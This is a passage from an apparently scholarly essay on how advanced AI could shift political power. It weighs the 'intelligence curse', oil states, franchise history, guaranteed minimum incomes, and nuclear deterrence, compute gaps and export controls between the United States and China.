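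2. People whose work is needed can withdraw it or take it elsewhere, so they can demand higher pay and better treatment.
3. AI systems then do the work better and more cheaply. Companies stop hiring, and governments collect their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use their systems.
4. Schools and welfare payments now cost money and bring in none. A government that keeps paying for them may fall behind rivals that spend the money on more AI.
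5. People without jobs cannot strike, and they have little money with which to resist cuts.

The "intelligence curse" is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect payments from AI companies to push other countries towards those higher figures.

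A common objection is that people will always want human teachers, so some jobs will survive. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want them, but the government will no longer have a financial reason to fund the schools.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar process as a worst case, not a forecast. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a butcher and a blacksmith, and owed them protection in return, but a rich family with capable robots would need nobody. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which then grow its food and clean its house. The family used to pay tax on its profits, its workers' wages and its shopping, but now it buys and sells nothing, so there are no transactions to tax. It also loses the daily contact with other people that might have made it care about them. This could happen even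 if AI were cheap and many companies sold it, because it results from the falling value of people's work.

These arguments show why support for ordinary people would lose some of its protection, but they don't show that governments would withdraw it. Governments already pay for many things that bring in no money, and Scott Alexander's arithmetic suggests that a guaranteed minimum would be very cheap after enormous growth. Competition between countries is most dangerous to the minimum before then, while it is still expensive. Suppose two countries would each grow by 30 per cent a year if they reinvested all they could. If one spends 1 per cent of its reinvestable money on a guaranteed minimum and the other reinvests everything, the first grows by 29.7 per cent a year, and after fifty years its rival is 12 per cent larger. If it spends 20 per cent, it grows by 24 per cent a year, and its rival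 ends up nearly 11 times as large.

### Why elites gave people the vote

In nineteenth-century Europe, the rich men who controlled the government gave poorer men the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that they did so because they feared revolution and couldn't prevent it with promises, since everyone could see that the rich might stop paying once the danger had passed. The vote made future payments believable because it let poorer people set the taxes themselves.

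Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later issued a correction to their formal model under the same title, but simple numbers illustrate the idea. Suppose the rich can pay the poor up to 10 units a year, and a revolution would gain the poor 5 units a year. The rich pay only in years when revolution is a threat. If that is one year in ten, their promise is worth an average of 1 unit a year, so the poor would do better to revolt. Giving the poor the vote prevents this, because they can then take 10 units every year. If revolution is a threat in nine years out of ten, the promise is worth an average of 9 units a year, and the rich can prevent a revolution without giving up power.

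A workers' movement that is always strong may therefore win benefits without winning the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains what happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced welfare programmes to prevent revolution, but real parliamentary democracy came only in 1919. In Britain, years of riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said the aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". More riots preceded the Act of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900.

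Elites may instead have extended the vote because they came to believe in wider voting rights, or because politicians hoped that new voters would reward their party. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before Sweden and Germany became democracies, and that Britain's Conservatives lost the election after they passed the 1867 Act. They do think changing values explain why British women won the vote, since the suffragettes' campaign never threatened revolution. So people have gained power without being able to force elites to share it. But Acemoglu and Robinson add that votes for women made little difference to how much the rich paid the poor, so the rich had less reason to resist.

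If this theory is right, AI could weaken a guaranteed minimum even if its owners sincerely promise to pay for it. Surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless, and people could then no longer rely on a promise that depended on the threat of revolt. The theory is more reassuring about countries where people already vote, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that elites cannot take the vote back. They defend this assumption by saying that excluding people is difficult once they have formed parties. A coup carried out with AI systems could make excluding them much easier.

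The model also shows why Carvalho's example of the robot factory matters. It assumes that governments can tax what people produce for the market but not what they produce at home. If a machine yields 10 units in the market and 4 at home, its owner will keep it in the market until the tax exceeds 60 per cent. If robots raise the home yield to 9, that limit falls to 10 per cent, so even voters who fully control the government could take only a tenth of what the machine produces. In a vastly richer economy a tenth might be plenty, and a government could also tax land, factories and computer chips directly, since these are harder to hide than work done at home.

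### What oil has done to democracy

Oil gives governments income without much work from their people, so oil states offer the closest existing test of the intelligence curse. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared the democracy scores, from 0 to 10, of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He adjusted for income, religion, past government and membership of the club of rich industrial countries. Countries as dependent on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than they otherwise would have. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them before it reaches the government.

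Ross suggests three ways oil could have this effect. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also pay for more police and soldiers. Finally, growth based on oil may fail to bring the education and varied jobs that help people organise.

Ross's result may be due to differences between oil countries and other countries that he did not measure. When he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, used data going back to 1800 to address this problem. Haber and Menaldo tested whether countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and compared these countries with neighbours that had few resources. They found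 no sign that resources made countries less democratic, and in many of their tests resources were associated with more democracy.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in "The Big Oil Change" (2014) that a long historical view obscures a turning point in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil until governments took over the industry and received the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, also consider whether the curse exists only in some periods or places. They point out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource money helped them industrialise, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

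The later period is the better guide to AI, since the worry is about income that reaches rulers without passing through anyone's wages. But Ross's results suggest that the danger is greatest in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points. If the average income were $8,000, the score would fall by only 0.16 points. On this evidence, AI income seems more likely to keep existing autocrats in power than to bring down rich democracies.

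AI might still be worse than oil. Drago and Laine point out that an oil state needs people to run its wells, army and ministries, and has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. A state with advanced AI would have neither constraint.

### Autocrats who pay, and what they pay for

Oil income alone doesn't determine how rulers treat their people. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to survive. Oman's sultan had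 faced an armed rebellion in the south.

Kuwaitis live under such a bargain, and their position is something like that of people who would live on the income from AI, because the state's money depends very little on what they produce. Oil provides about nine-tenths of government revenue. Citizens pay no income tax and receive free health care and education, cheap electricity and help with housing. Roughly four in five employed citizens work for the state, and foreigners do most of the work in private companies.

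These benefits have been generous and durable. In January 2011, as protests spread from Tunisia, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and more than a year of free basic food, officially to mark two national anniversaries. In 2016, when oil was cheap, the government wanted to raise electricity prices. The elected National Assembly let it do so for foreigners and businesses but exempted citizens' homes. The assembly was the strongest in the Gulf, although the ruling family chose the government and emirs had twice suspended the assembly for years at a time.

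In May 2024 the emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The welfare state continued, but the government began to revoke citizenship on a large scale. The news agency AFP counted more than 37,000 people who lost it between August 2024 and May 2025. At least 26,000 were women, most of whom had become Kuwaiti by marrying citizens. Officials promised that these women would keep their social benefits. One woman learned that she had lost her citizenship when her bank card stopped working because the bank had temporarily frozen her account.

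The government had used the same power in 2014, when it revoked the citizenship of several critics, including the owner of an opposition television channel. Kuwaiti law keeps most decisions about nationality out of the courts. The guaranteed minimum is therefore secure for Kuwaitis as a group but much less so for any individual, since the state can end someone's benefits by revoking their citizenship, without changing what it owes to citizens.

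Most people in Kuwait were never covered. Foreigners make up about two-thirds of the population of nearly 5 million, and their right to stay usually depends on an employer. Kuwait also has about 100,000 stateless people, known as Bidoon, many of whose families have lived there for generations. A government that shared out AI wealth would likewise have to decide who counted as a member, and people without power would have no say.

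Kuwait is evidence against the strongest form of the claim, that a guaranteed minimum can't last without political power. Its welfare state has lasted for decades, through two earlier suspensions of the assembly. But its rulers still rely on citizens to staff the army, police and ministries, and have reason to fear unrest, as the 2011 payments suggest. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that fear, and doubt that benefits won by threatening revolt would outlast the threat.

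Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the curse. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and pays for public services. But by the time Norway found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials, working courts and a press that watched how the government spent money. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, doubts that countries without these advantages could easily copy Norway's success. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

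This suggests that people should secure political power before the new income arrives. It doesn't show that votes alone are enough, because Norway still gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs its people to work. Norwegians are protected by both their votes and their labour, and no democracy has yet stopped needing its voters' labour.

### Whether pensioners show that people can live without leverage

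Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think this pessimism may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour it values little, including people who are old, disabled or destitute. Trammell and Ho argue that such payments can last even if the recipients have no leverage, because the rich enforce the arrangement on one another. A rich person who cheats on taxes faces a legal system funded by other people's taxes, and those people keep paying because they would face the same punishment if they stopped. In principle, this could continue forever.

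Pensioners still have political power, however. In the United States, about three-quarters of people over 65 vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25. Carvalho treats the political damage from ending Social Security, the public pension, as an obvious reason why no government would try. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in "How Policies Make Citizens" (2003) that the pension made older Americans more politically active by giving them the time and money to take part and a benefit to defend.

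American welfare policy since 1996 suggests that such power matters. That year Congress replaced cash assistance for poor families with a more limited programme, and left pensions alone. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 68 of every 100 poor families with children received cash assistance in 1996, but 21 did in 2020. The same law barred most new legal immigrants, who can't vote in federal elections, from many federal benefits for five years. Votes may not fully explain these choices, because many Americans think that pensioners have earned their payments and that poor parents should work.

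Evidence from other countries gives less support to the idea that votes protect pensions. In a 2004 study, Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990. After adjusting for differences such as income and the age of the population, they found that democracies spent about as much on pensions and other social programmes as countries without free elections. So something besides voting must sustain pensions. It could be the threat of unrest, or the usefulness of a pension as a reward for a lifetime of work. Both would weaken if AI replaced workers and soldiers.

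Workers probably also vote for pensions partly to look after their relatives and their future selves. Many would have to support their own parents if the state did not, and nearly all expect to grow old. The owners of AI companies would have no such reason to support everyone else, because few would expect to need a basic income or have relatives who needed one.

People with severe disabilities are better evidence for Trammell and Ho. Some will never do paid work and cannot vote or organise, yet rich countries pay for their care. Relatives often campaign on their behalf, and anyone could become disabled, but a sense of duty surely explains some of the support. It is uncertain how much care governments would pay for out of duty alone, because disabled people have always lived among voters and workers whom governments had other reasons to listen to.

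If AI replaced most workers, voting could protect recipients of a guaranteed minimum better than it does now. Pensioners are a minority and need other people's support, but people living on AI income would be nearly the whole electorate. As long as elections decided policy, they could defend the guaranteed minimum with their own votes. However, they would lose the support of a large working population that also pays the taxes. A few AI owners would pay instead, and they could agree to stop far more easily than 100 million taxpayers could.

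Trammell and Ho accept this kind of weakness. The arrangement they describe could sustain a generous guaranteed minimum, but equally a tiny one or none, and a shock or a new agreement among the rich could change which of these people get. They therefore see why people might want some control over the machines, so that they could switch them off much as strikers withdraw their labour.

### How much power a floor needs

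How serious this is for a material sufficientarian depends on how long the floor has to last. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the people in charge abolish it, it has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100. If nobody can restore it, it will almost certainly disappear eventually. But if people without it have enough power to give them a 10 per cent chance of restoring it each year, the floor is in place about 91 per cent of the time over the long run, even though the yearly risk of abolition is the same.

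Someone who wants people to have enough for the next ten years could reasonably rely on a benevolent owner, but ensuring that they and their children have enough for life requires a way to correct the owner's mistakes or changes of heart. A purely material sufficientarianism is therefore consistent, but it gives people a strong reason to want political power as well as income.

People who rely on a guaranteed minimum don't need as much power as the owners, but they do need to be able to stop others from abolishing it or deciding that they no longer qualify. A veto over changes to the payments could give them this power, as could a constitutional right that courts and soldiers would enforce against the owners. A sufficientarian can ask for this protection and still accept that the owners have more influence over everything else. But like other protections against domination, it would have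 to grow stronger as the owners gained new ways to get around it.

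## Military power between states: superiority, parity or enough to deter

Governments have long argued over whether a state needs to be stronger than its rivals, as strong as they are, or only strong enough to deter an attack. Advanced AI makes the question urgent for the United States and China, because each could gain enormously from it and still fear the other's gains.

### Absolute and relative gains

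Scholars of international relations disagree about which gains states pursue. Liberal institutionalists assume that states mainly want to become better off themselves, so two states will cooperate if both benefit and neither can easily cheat. Realists reply that no authority above states can stop the strong from attacking the weak, so each state must also worry about what its partner gains. The best-known statement of the realist case is Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). In a passage quoted by the political scientist Lieshout, Grieco says a state will refuse even "large absolute gains" if it expects its partners to gain more.

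Grieco expressed the idea as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds a gap in the partner's favour. Suppose a deal brings one state 5 units and the other 8. The first state accepts if k is 0.5, since the deal is then worth 3.5 to it, but refuses if k is 2, since the deal is then worth −1. States that fear each other have a higher k than allies do. If the two groups in the invented society were states, the weaker would gain 99 units from AI and the stronger 29,997. The weaker state would turn down hundredfold growth if its k were above about 0.003.

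The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that such fears matter less when there are many states. With only two states, the partner's extra 3 units leave the first state further behind its only rival. With nine others outside the deal, the first state falls 3 units behind its partner but moves 5 units ahead of each of the nine. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal offered a proof that didn't need them. Mosher still thought the result depended on two inaccurate assumptions (*Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, 2003). Even if Snidal is right, his result offers little reassurance about AI, because the contest at the frontier is mostly between two states.

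In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) models states that care only about their own absolute gains, but a state that gains more may later use its advantage to attack. Suppose one state gains 5 units from a deal and its partner gains 8, and the partner could use its lead to seize 6 units from the first state. If the partner would lose 10 units by fighting, it won't attack, and the first state can safely accept the deal. If the partner would lose only 1, it will attack, and the first state will end up worse off than if it had refused. States therefore have to worry about relative gains when an attacker would lose little by using force, and can largely ignore them when it would lose a lot.

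### How much is enough

Nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to attack a state that can strike back with them. Second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. This capability led American strategists to a kind of sufficientarianism, because a state that can do enough damage in return doesn't need to match its enemy's arsenal.

In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, set a numerical standard for how much force was enough to deter the Soviet Union. After a surprise attack, the United States should still be able to kill between a quarter and a third of the Soviet population and destroy two-thirds of Soviet industry. He later lowered this to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry. Alain Enthoven, who had run McNamara's office of systems analysis, and Wayne Smith published the underlying estimates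 in "How Much Is Enough?" (1971).

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

Using 800 warheads instead of 400 would have destroyed almost no additional industry, and few people believed that a government undeterred by losing 30 per cent of its population would be deterred by losing 39 per cent. This gave McNamara a reason to draw the line roughly where he did. Most sufficientarians cannot give a comparable reason for where they set an income threshold. But he used these criteria mainly to refuse the armed forces' requests for more weapons, and American war plans continued to include many military targets as well as cities.

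Richard Nixon had campaigned for the presidency on a promise of military superiority. At a press conference in January 1969, a week after taking office, he said he preferred the word "sufficiency" to either "superiority" or "parity". A directive that June defined sufficiency as requiring the United States to be able to retaliate after an all-out surprise attack, to give the Soviet Union no incentive to strike first in a crisis, and to limit the damage from small or accidental attacks. It also set a relative standard, that the Soviet Union must not be able to cause significantly more death and destruction than it would suffer. The deputy defence secretary, David Packard, said that "sufficiency" was a good word to use in a speech but meant nothing beyond that.

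Under minimum deterrence, a state needs only enough warheads to survive a first strike and destroy a few of its enemy's cities. China's policy was close to this for decades. Zhao's *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) describes a modest strategy that aimed to make China and the United States vulnerable to each other rather than match the American arsenal. Tellis's *Striking Asymmetries* (2022) calls India's nuclear posture remarkably conservative and attributes this to the strength of its conventional forces. Pakistan, which fears those forces, has expanded its nuclear arsenal much faster and wants weapons it could use in battle. A state may therefore find it easier to settle for a minimum deterrent if it isn't far behind in other kinds of power.

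### What a second strike protects

The protection can depend very little on relative power. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment made this point in a 2025 analysis, which a Bulgarian news site published as *Може ли изкуственият интелект да промени ядреното сдържане*. The American economy is nearly 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to make either country do what it wants, largely because of their nuclear weapons. The gap with North Korea is wider than the 300 to 1 ratio in the invented society.

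China has about 620 warheads and the United States 3,700, according to Federation of American Scientists estimates reported in Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. If an American first strike destroyed 95 per cent of China's warheads, the remaining 31 could still destroy many cities. Doubling the American arsenal would not reduce that number unless it also increased the share destroyed.

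But nuclear deterrence offers limited protection. A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable in response to an invasion but much less so in response to a tariff or a dispute over fishing grounds, so relative economic and conventional military strength still matters in most quarrels. Deterrence also protects governments more reliably than people. North Korea's weapons help keep foreign armies out but don't protect North Koreans from their own rulers, who might use AI to control them further. And only nine states have nuclear weapons, so most states must rely on allies, distance or law.

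### Whether AI could take away the second strike

A state's threshold for deterrence can be absolute even though the arsenal it needs to meet that threshold is relative to its rival's capabilities. Suppose a government thinks 20 warheads must reach their targets. If 5 per cent of its arsenal would survive a first strike and every surviving warhead would get through, it needs 400. If missile defences would stop half of the surviving warheads, it needs 800. If better detection then cut the share surviving to 1 per cent, it would need 4,000. Pettit's safeguards against domination likewise have an absolute threshold, but what is needed to meet it depends on the power of others.

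AI could affect every part of this calculation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems very quickly. States that feared losing their weapons this way would put them on a hair trigger and react to increasingly ambiguous signs of attack. AI could also improve missile defence, including by helping to stop missiles before launch. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing American use of AI in these "left of launch" operations. They involve predicting a launch and disabling the weapon first, which is hard to distinguish from an attack.

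The pace of change may matter as much as any particular technology. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due for completion in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly accelerated science, a rival could find ways to defeat these weapons faster than the United States could replace them.

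Winter-Levy and Lalwani think undermining deterrence will still be difficult. Even very good AI might fail to find a mobile missile hidden under a bridge or pick out a submarine's sound from ocean noise. An attacker would also have to destroy hundreds of targets on land, in the air and at sea simultaneously, with no room for error. The other side would adapt with better hiding places, decoys and defences, as nuclear states always have.

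A hidden arsenal is hard to destroy completely if each weapon survives or fails independently. Suppose a state has 100 hidden launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is about 0.6 per cent, and it rises to only 37 per cent if the chance for each launcher is 99 per cent. But a cyberattack that blocked the launch order could disable all 100 at once, so command networks may be a more serious weakness than the hiding places. States can reduce this risk by letting submarine crews or local commanders launch without new orders, but that gives more people the ability to start a nuclear war.

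Chinese researchers worry that AI could help the United States find and destroy China's nuclear missiles. In November 2026 The New York Times reported on more than 100 recent Chinese studies, many by military researchers. According to Clubic, two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences estimated that AI could help the United States cut its nuclear decision time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst quoted in UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, said China feared that the United States would be able to strike any weapon as soon as it moved or left its hiding place. But La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that the studies report fears and forecasts. They don't show that AI can already find Chinese missiles.

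Such fears can be dangerous even if they are mistaken, because governments act on what they believe. China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and in July tested a long-range missile from a submarine. The Pentagon expects it to have around 1,000 warheads by 2030. China could be doing this to keep enough weapons safe as American capabilities improve. But Marshall Billingslea, a former US arms control envoy, testified that China wanted at least parity and probably superiority, and was preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack instead of waiting to absorb one (Lokmat Times, *US Senate sounds alarm on China’s nuclear surge, AI war risks*, 2025).

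Warhead numbers can't show which explanation is right, since a state that feared losing its second-strike capability and a state that wanted parity would both build more. Zhao adds a third possibility, that by "strategic stability" Chinese leaders mean above all an American willingness to accept the legitimacy of China's political system and live peacefully alongside it. This is closer to relational egalitarianism than to either sufficiency or superiority, because it concerns how the two states regard each other. If that is what China's leaders want, a guarantee that some of their missiles would survive a first strike wouldn't satisfy them.

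Diplomacy has made only modest progress. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but no official talks followed on AI's role in those decisions. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, the United States and Russia announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risk. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that Xi and Donald Trump had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. But Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told The New York Times that AI will shape the information people use to decide whether to launch, even if it never makes the decision itself.

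### A decisive strategic advantage

If one state could disarm all the others, only relative power would matter. In "Superintelligence" (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Stead and Hobbs describe a military version, in which AI lets one actor neutralise its adversaries' deterrents and defences.

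*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how the loss of second-strike capability changes the incentive to attack. Attacking is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I is the up-front cost. If the damage is 1,000 units and the up-front cost is 1, the prize must be worth more than (1 + 1,000(1 − π))/π.

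| Chance of disarming the enemy | Prize needed to justify attacking |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9,010 |
| 50% | 1,002 |
| 90% | 112 |
| 99% | 11 |

As an attack's chance of success rises from 10 to 99 per cent, the prize needed to justify it becomes about 800 times smaller, so a government could find it worthwhile to fight over disputes that would not previously have justified risking nuclear war. In Powell's terms, force has become cheap. A state that saw its rival's chances improving would also have a reason to attack before they improved further.

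The paper argues that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, already lacks this restraint. It assumes that the winner will dominate the loser in every domain, so the loser has no second strike and gains no safety by waiting. However, a state that loses the race still has its missiles and submarines when its rival wins, and it can retaliate unless the winner can quickly find or disable them. The model therefore shows what would follow if AGI brought a decisive advantage, but gives no reason to expect that it would.

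Two equally strong states can become less secure as both build up their forces. In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when attacker and defender increase their investment together, the growth can favour the attacker at first and the defender later. In a ground war between two small armies, for example, the defender must leave most of a long border unguarded, so reinforcing both armies gives the attacker more force to send through a gap. Once the defender can cover the whole border, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

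Software can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten security flaws, the attacker and defender are equally likely to find each one, and an attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender missed.

| Each side's chance of finding each flaw | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The two sides remain equally skilled throughout, but attacks become ten times more likely to succeed before the danger recedes. Under the ratio rule for contests, equal growth would have left the chance of success unchanged. If AI improves both sides' cyber abilities, the middle of the transition may therefore be the most dangerous period, and parity wouldn't prevent that. Whether the danger later recedes also depends on defenders using the abilities AI gives them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns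 that many organisations may not invest in defence at all.

The pattern doesn't hold for every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation, with missiles probably favouring attack. If defences grow in proportion to an attack and still stop 90 per cent of missiles, raising the attack from 10 missiles to 1,000 raises the number that get through from 1 to 100. This makes cities harder to defend but helps deterrence, because a retaliating state is also an attacker. The greatest threat to a second strike is therefore probably whatever prevents missiles from being launched.

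### The gap in computing power

Computing power is the easiest part of the AI contest to measure. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, uses satellite images and other evidence to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives estimates for the world's largest, in Tennessee.

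| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current capacity, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Projected capacity | 141,000 in early 2028 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

Horinger has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity but about 18 per cent of its power supply and cost, because Huawei's chips do less work for the same electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch AI's view that the gap is narrowing but won't close this decade.

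Chinese companies also use many foreign chips, so counting only Huawei's own sites understates their computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and will have 8.8 million in 2027. These figures include imported, smuggled and rented chips. The institute puts the American lead in computing for training AI at about 16 to 1, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

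A large lead in computing can therefore produce a small lead in capability, though six months could matter a great deal if AI were rapidly improving itself. Neither figure measures how close the United States is to being able to disarm China. That would also require sensors in the ocean to find submarines and weapons within reach to destroy them, which more chips do not provide.

Epoch AI also projects that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, will fall from 73:1 in 2026 to 11:1 in 2028, while its advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3:1 to 9:1. Multiplying the two gives an overall lead that falls from about 200:1 to about 100:1. The United States would still be far ahead on any relative measure, even though China would be gaining ground.

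### Keeping a lead

Export controls are the main American policy for staying ahead of China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping them because selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the controls to rented computing. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, anyone supplying chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents. The newsletter estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of China's computing and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. By the end of 2028, each additional 10% of this rented computing that the rule stops would have set China's frontier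 computing back by a little over a month. How much it stops will depend on enforcement, since chips already leak through intermediaries and the rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems.

Some proposals set a relative limit. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, suggested capping China's total AI computing at 10 per cent of American capacity, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. If American capacity grew tenfold, China's could too. The cap would preserve the American lead, but it wouldn't keep China below any particular threshold of dangerous capability, such as being able to design new biological weapons.

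Other supporters of a lead give no number. Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can safely slow AI development only by as much as their lead over autocracies allows, so they should keep that lead as large as possible. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation. A sufficiency standard at least specifies when a state can stop seeking more military power.

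Realists have the strongest reason to support export controls, particularly if they expect AI to give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage. If the leader can disarm everyone else, the United States cannot be secure in second place, however capable its AI is in absolute terms. But China can reason the same way, and an American lead large enough to threaten Chinese missiles would give China reason to build more warheads, put them on higher alert, or act before the gap widened. Controls fit a sufficientarian policy better if they keep dangerous capabilities from being used against the United States while leaving China confident that it could still retaliate.

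### Preserving mutual deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence for AI, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made a dangerous bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, covertly at first and then, if necessary, through open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter any state from making such a bid.

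They argue that states must work to maintain such a balance, as they did with nuclear deterrence. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their own missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to retaliation. For AI, they recommend that states make clear how they would respond to different provocations, build data centres away from cities, monitor one another's projects, and keep large stocks of chips away from rogue regimes.

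MAIM is a sufficientarian policy because a weaker state doesn't need equal AI, only enough ability to stop its rival's. But a nuclear second strike can come after the enemy has attacked, whereas sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds. The weaker state must therefore detect the project in time, judge correctly how close it is to success, and be able to reach computers that its rival will try to hide and defend. As AI improves the rival's cyber defences, the weaker state's ability to sabotage the project may come to depend on its relative strength. The nuclear precedent also suggests that such restraint may not last, since the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

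Protecting existing second-strike capabilities is a simpler aim. States could agree not to attack each other's nuclear command networks or track each other's missile submarines, for example, though a ban on tracking would be hard to verify. The strongest argument for this aim comes from Powell's model, which implies that states can accept others gaining more from AI than they do as long as an attack would be ruinous for the attacker.

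Longtermists have reason to favor a balance of power between several states, because it prevents one government from deciding the whole future and makes a war to disarm a rival less tempting. But they also have reason to oppose a principle allowing every state enough weapons to deter every other. It would spread nuclear weapons to far more governments, and a single reckless one could cause a catastrophe.

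### Sharing the benefits or the control

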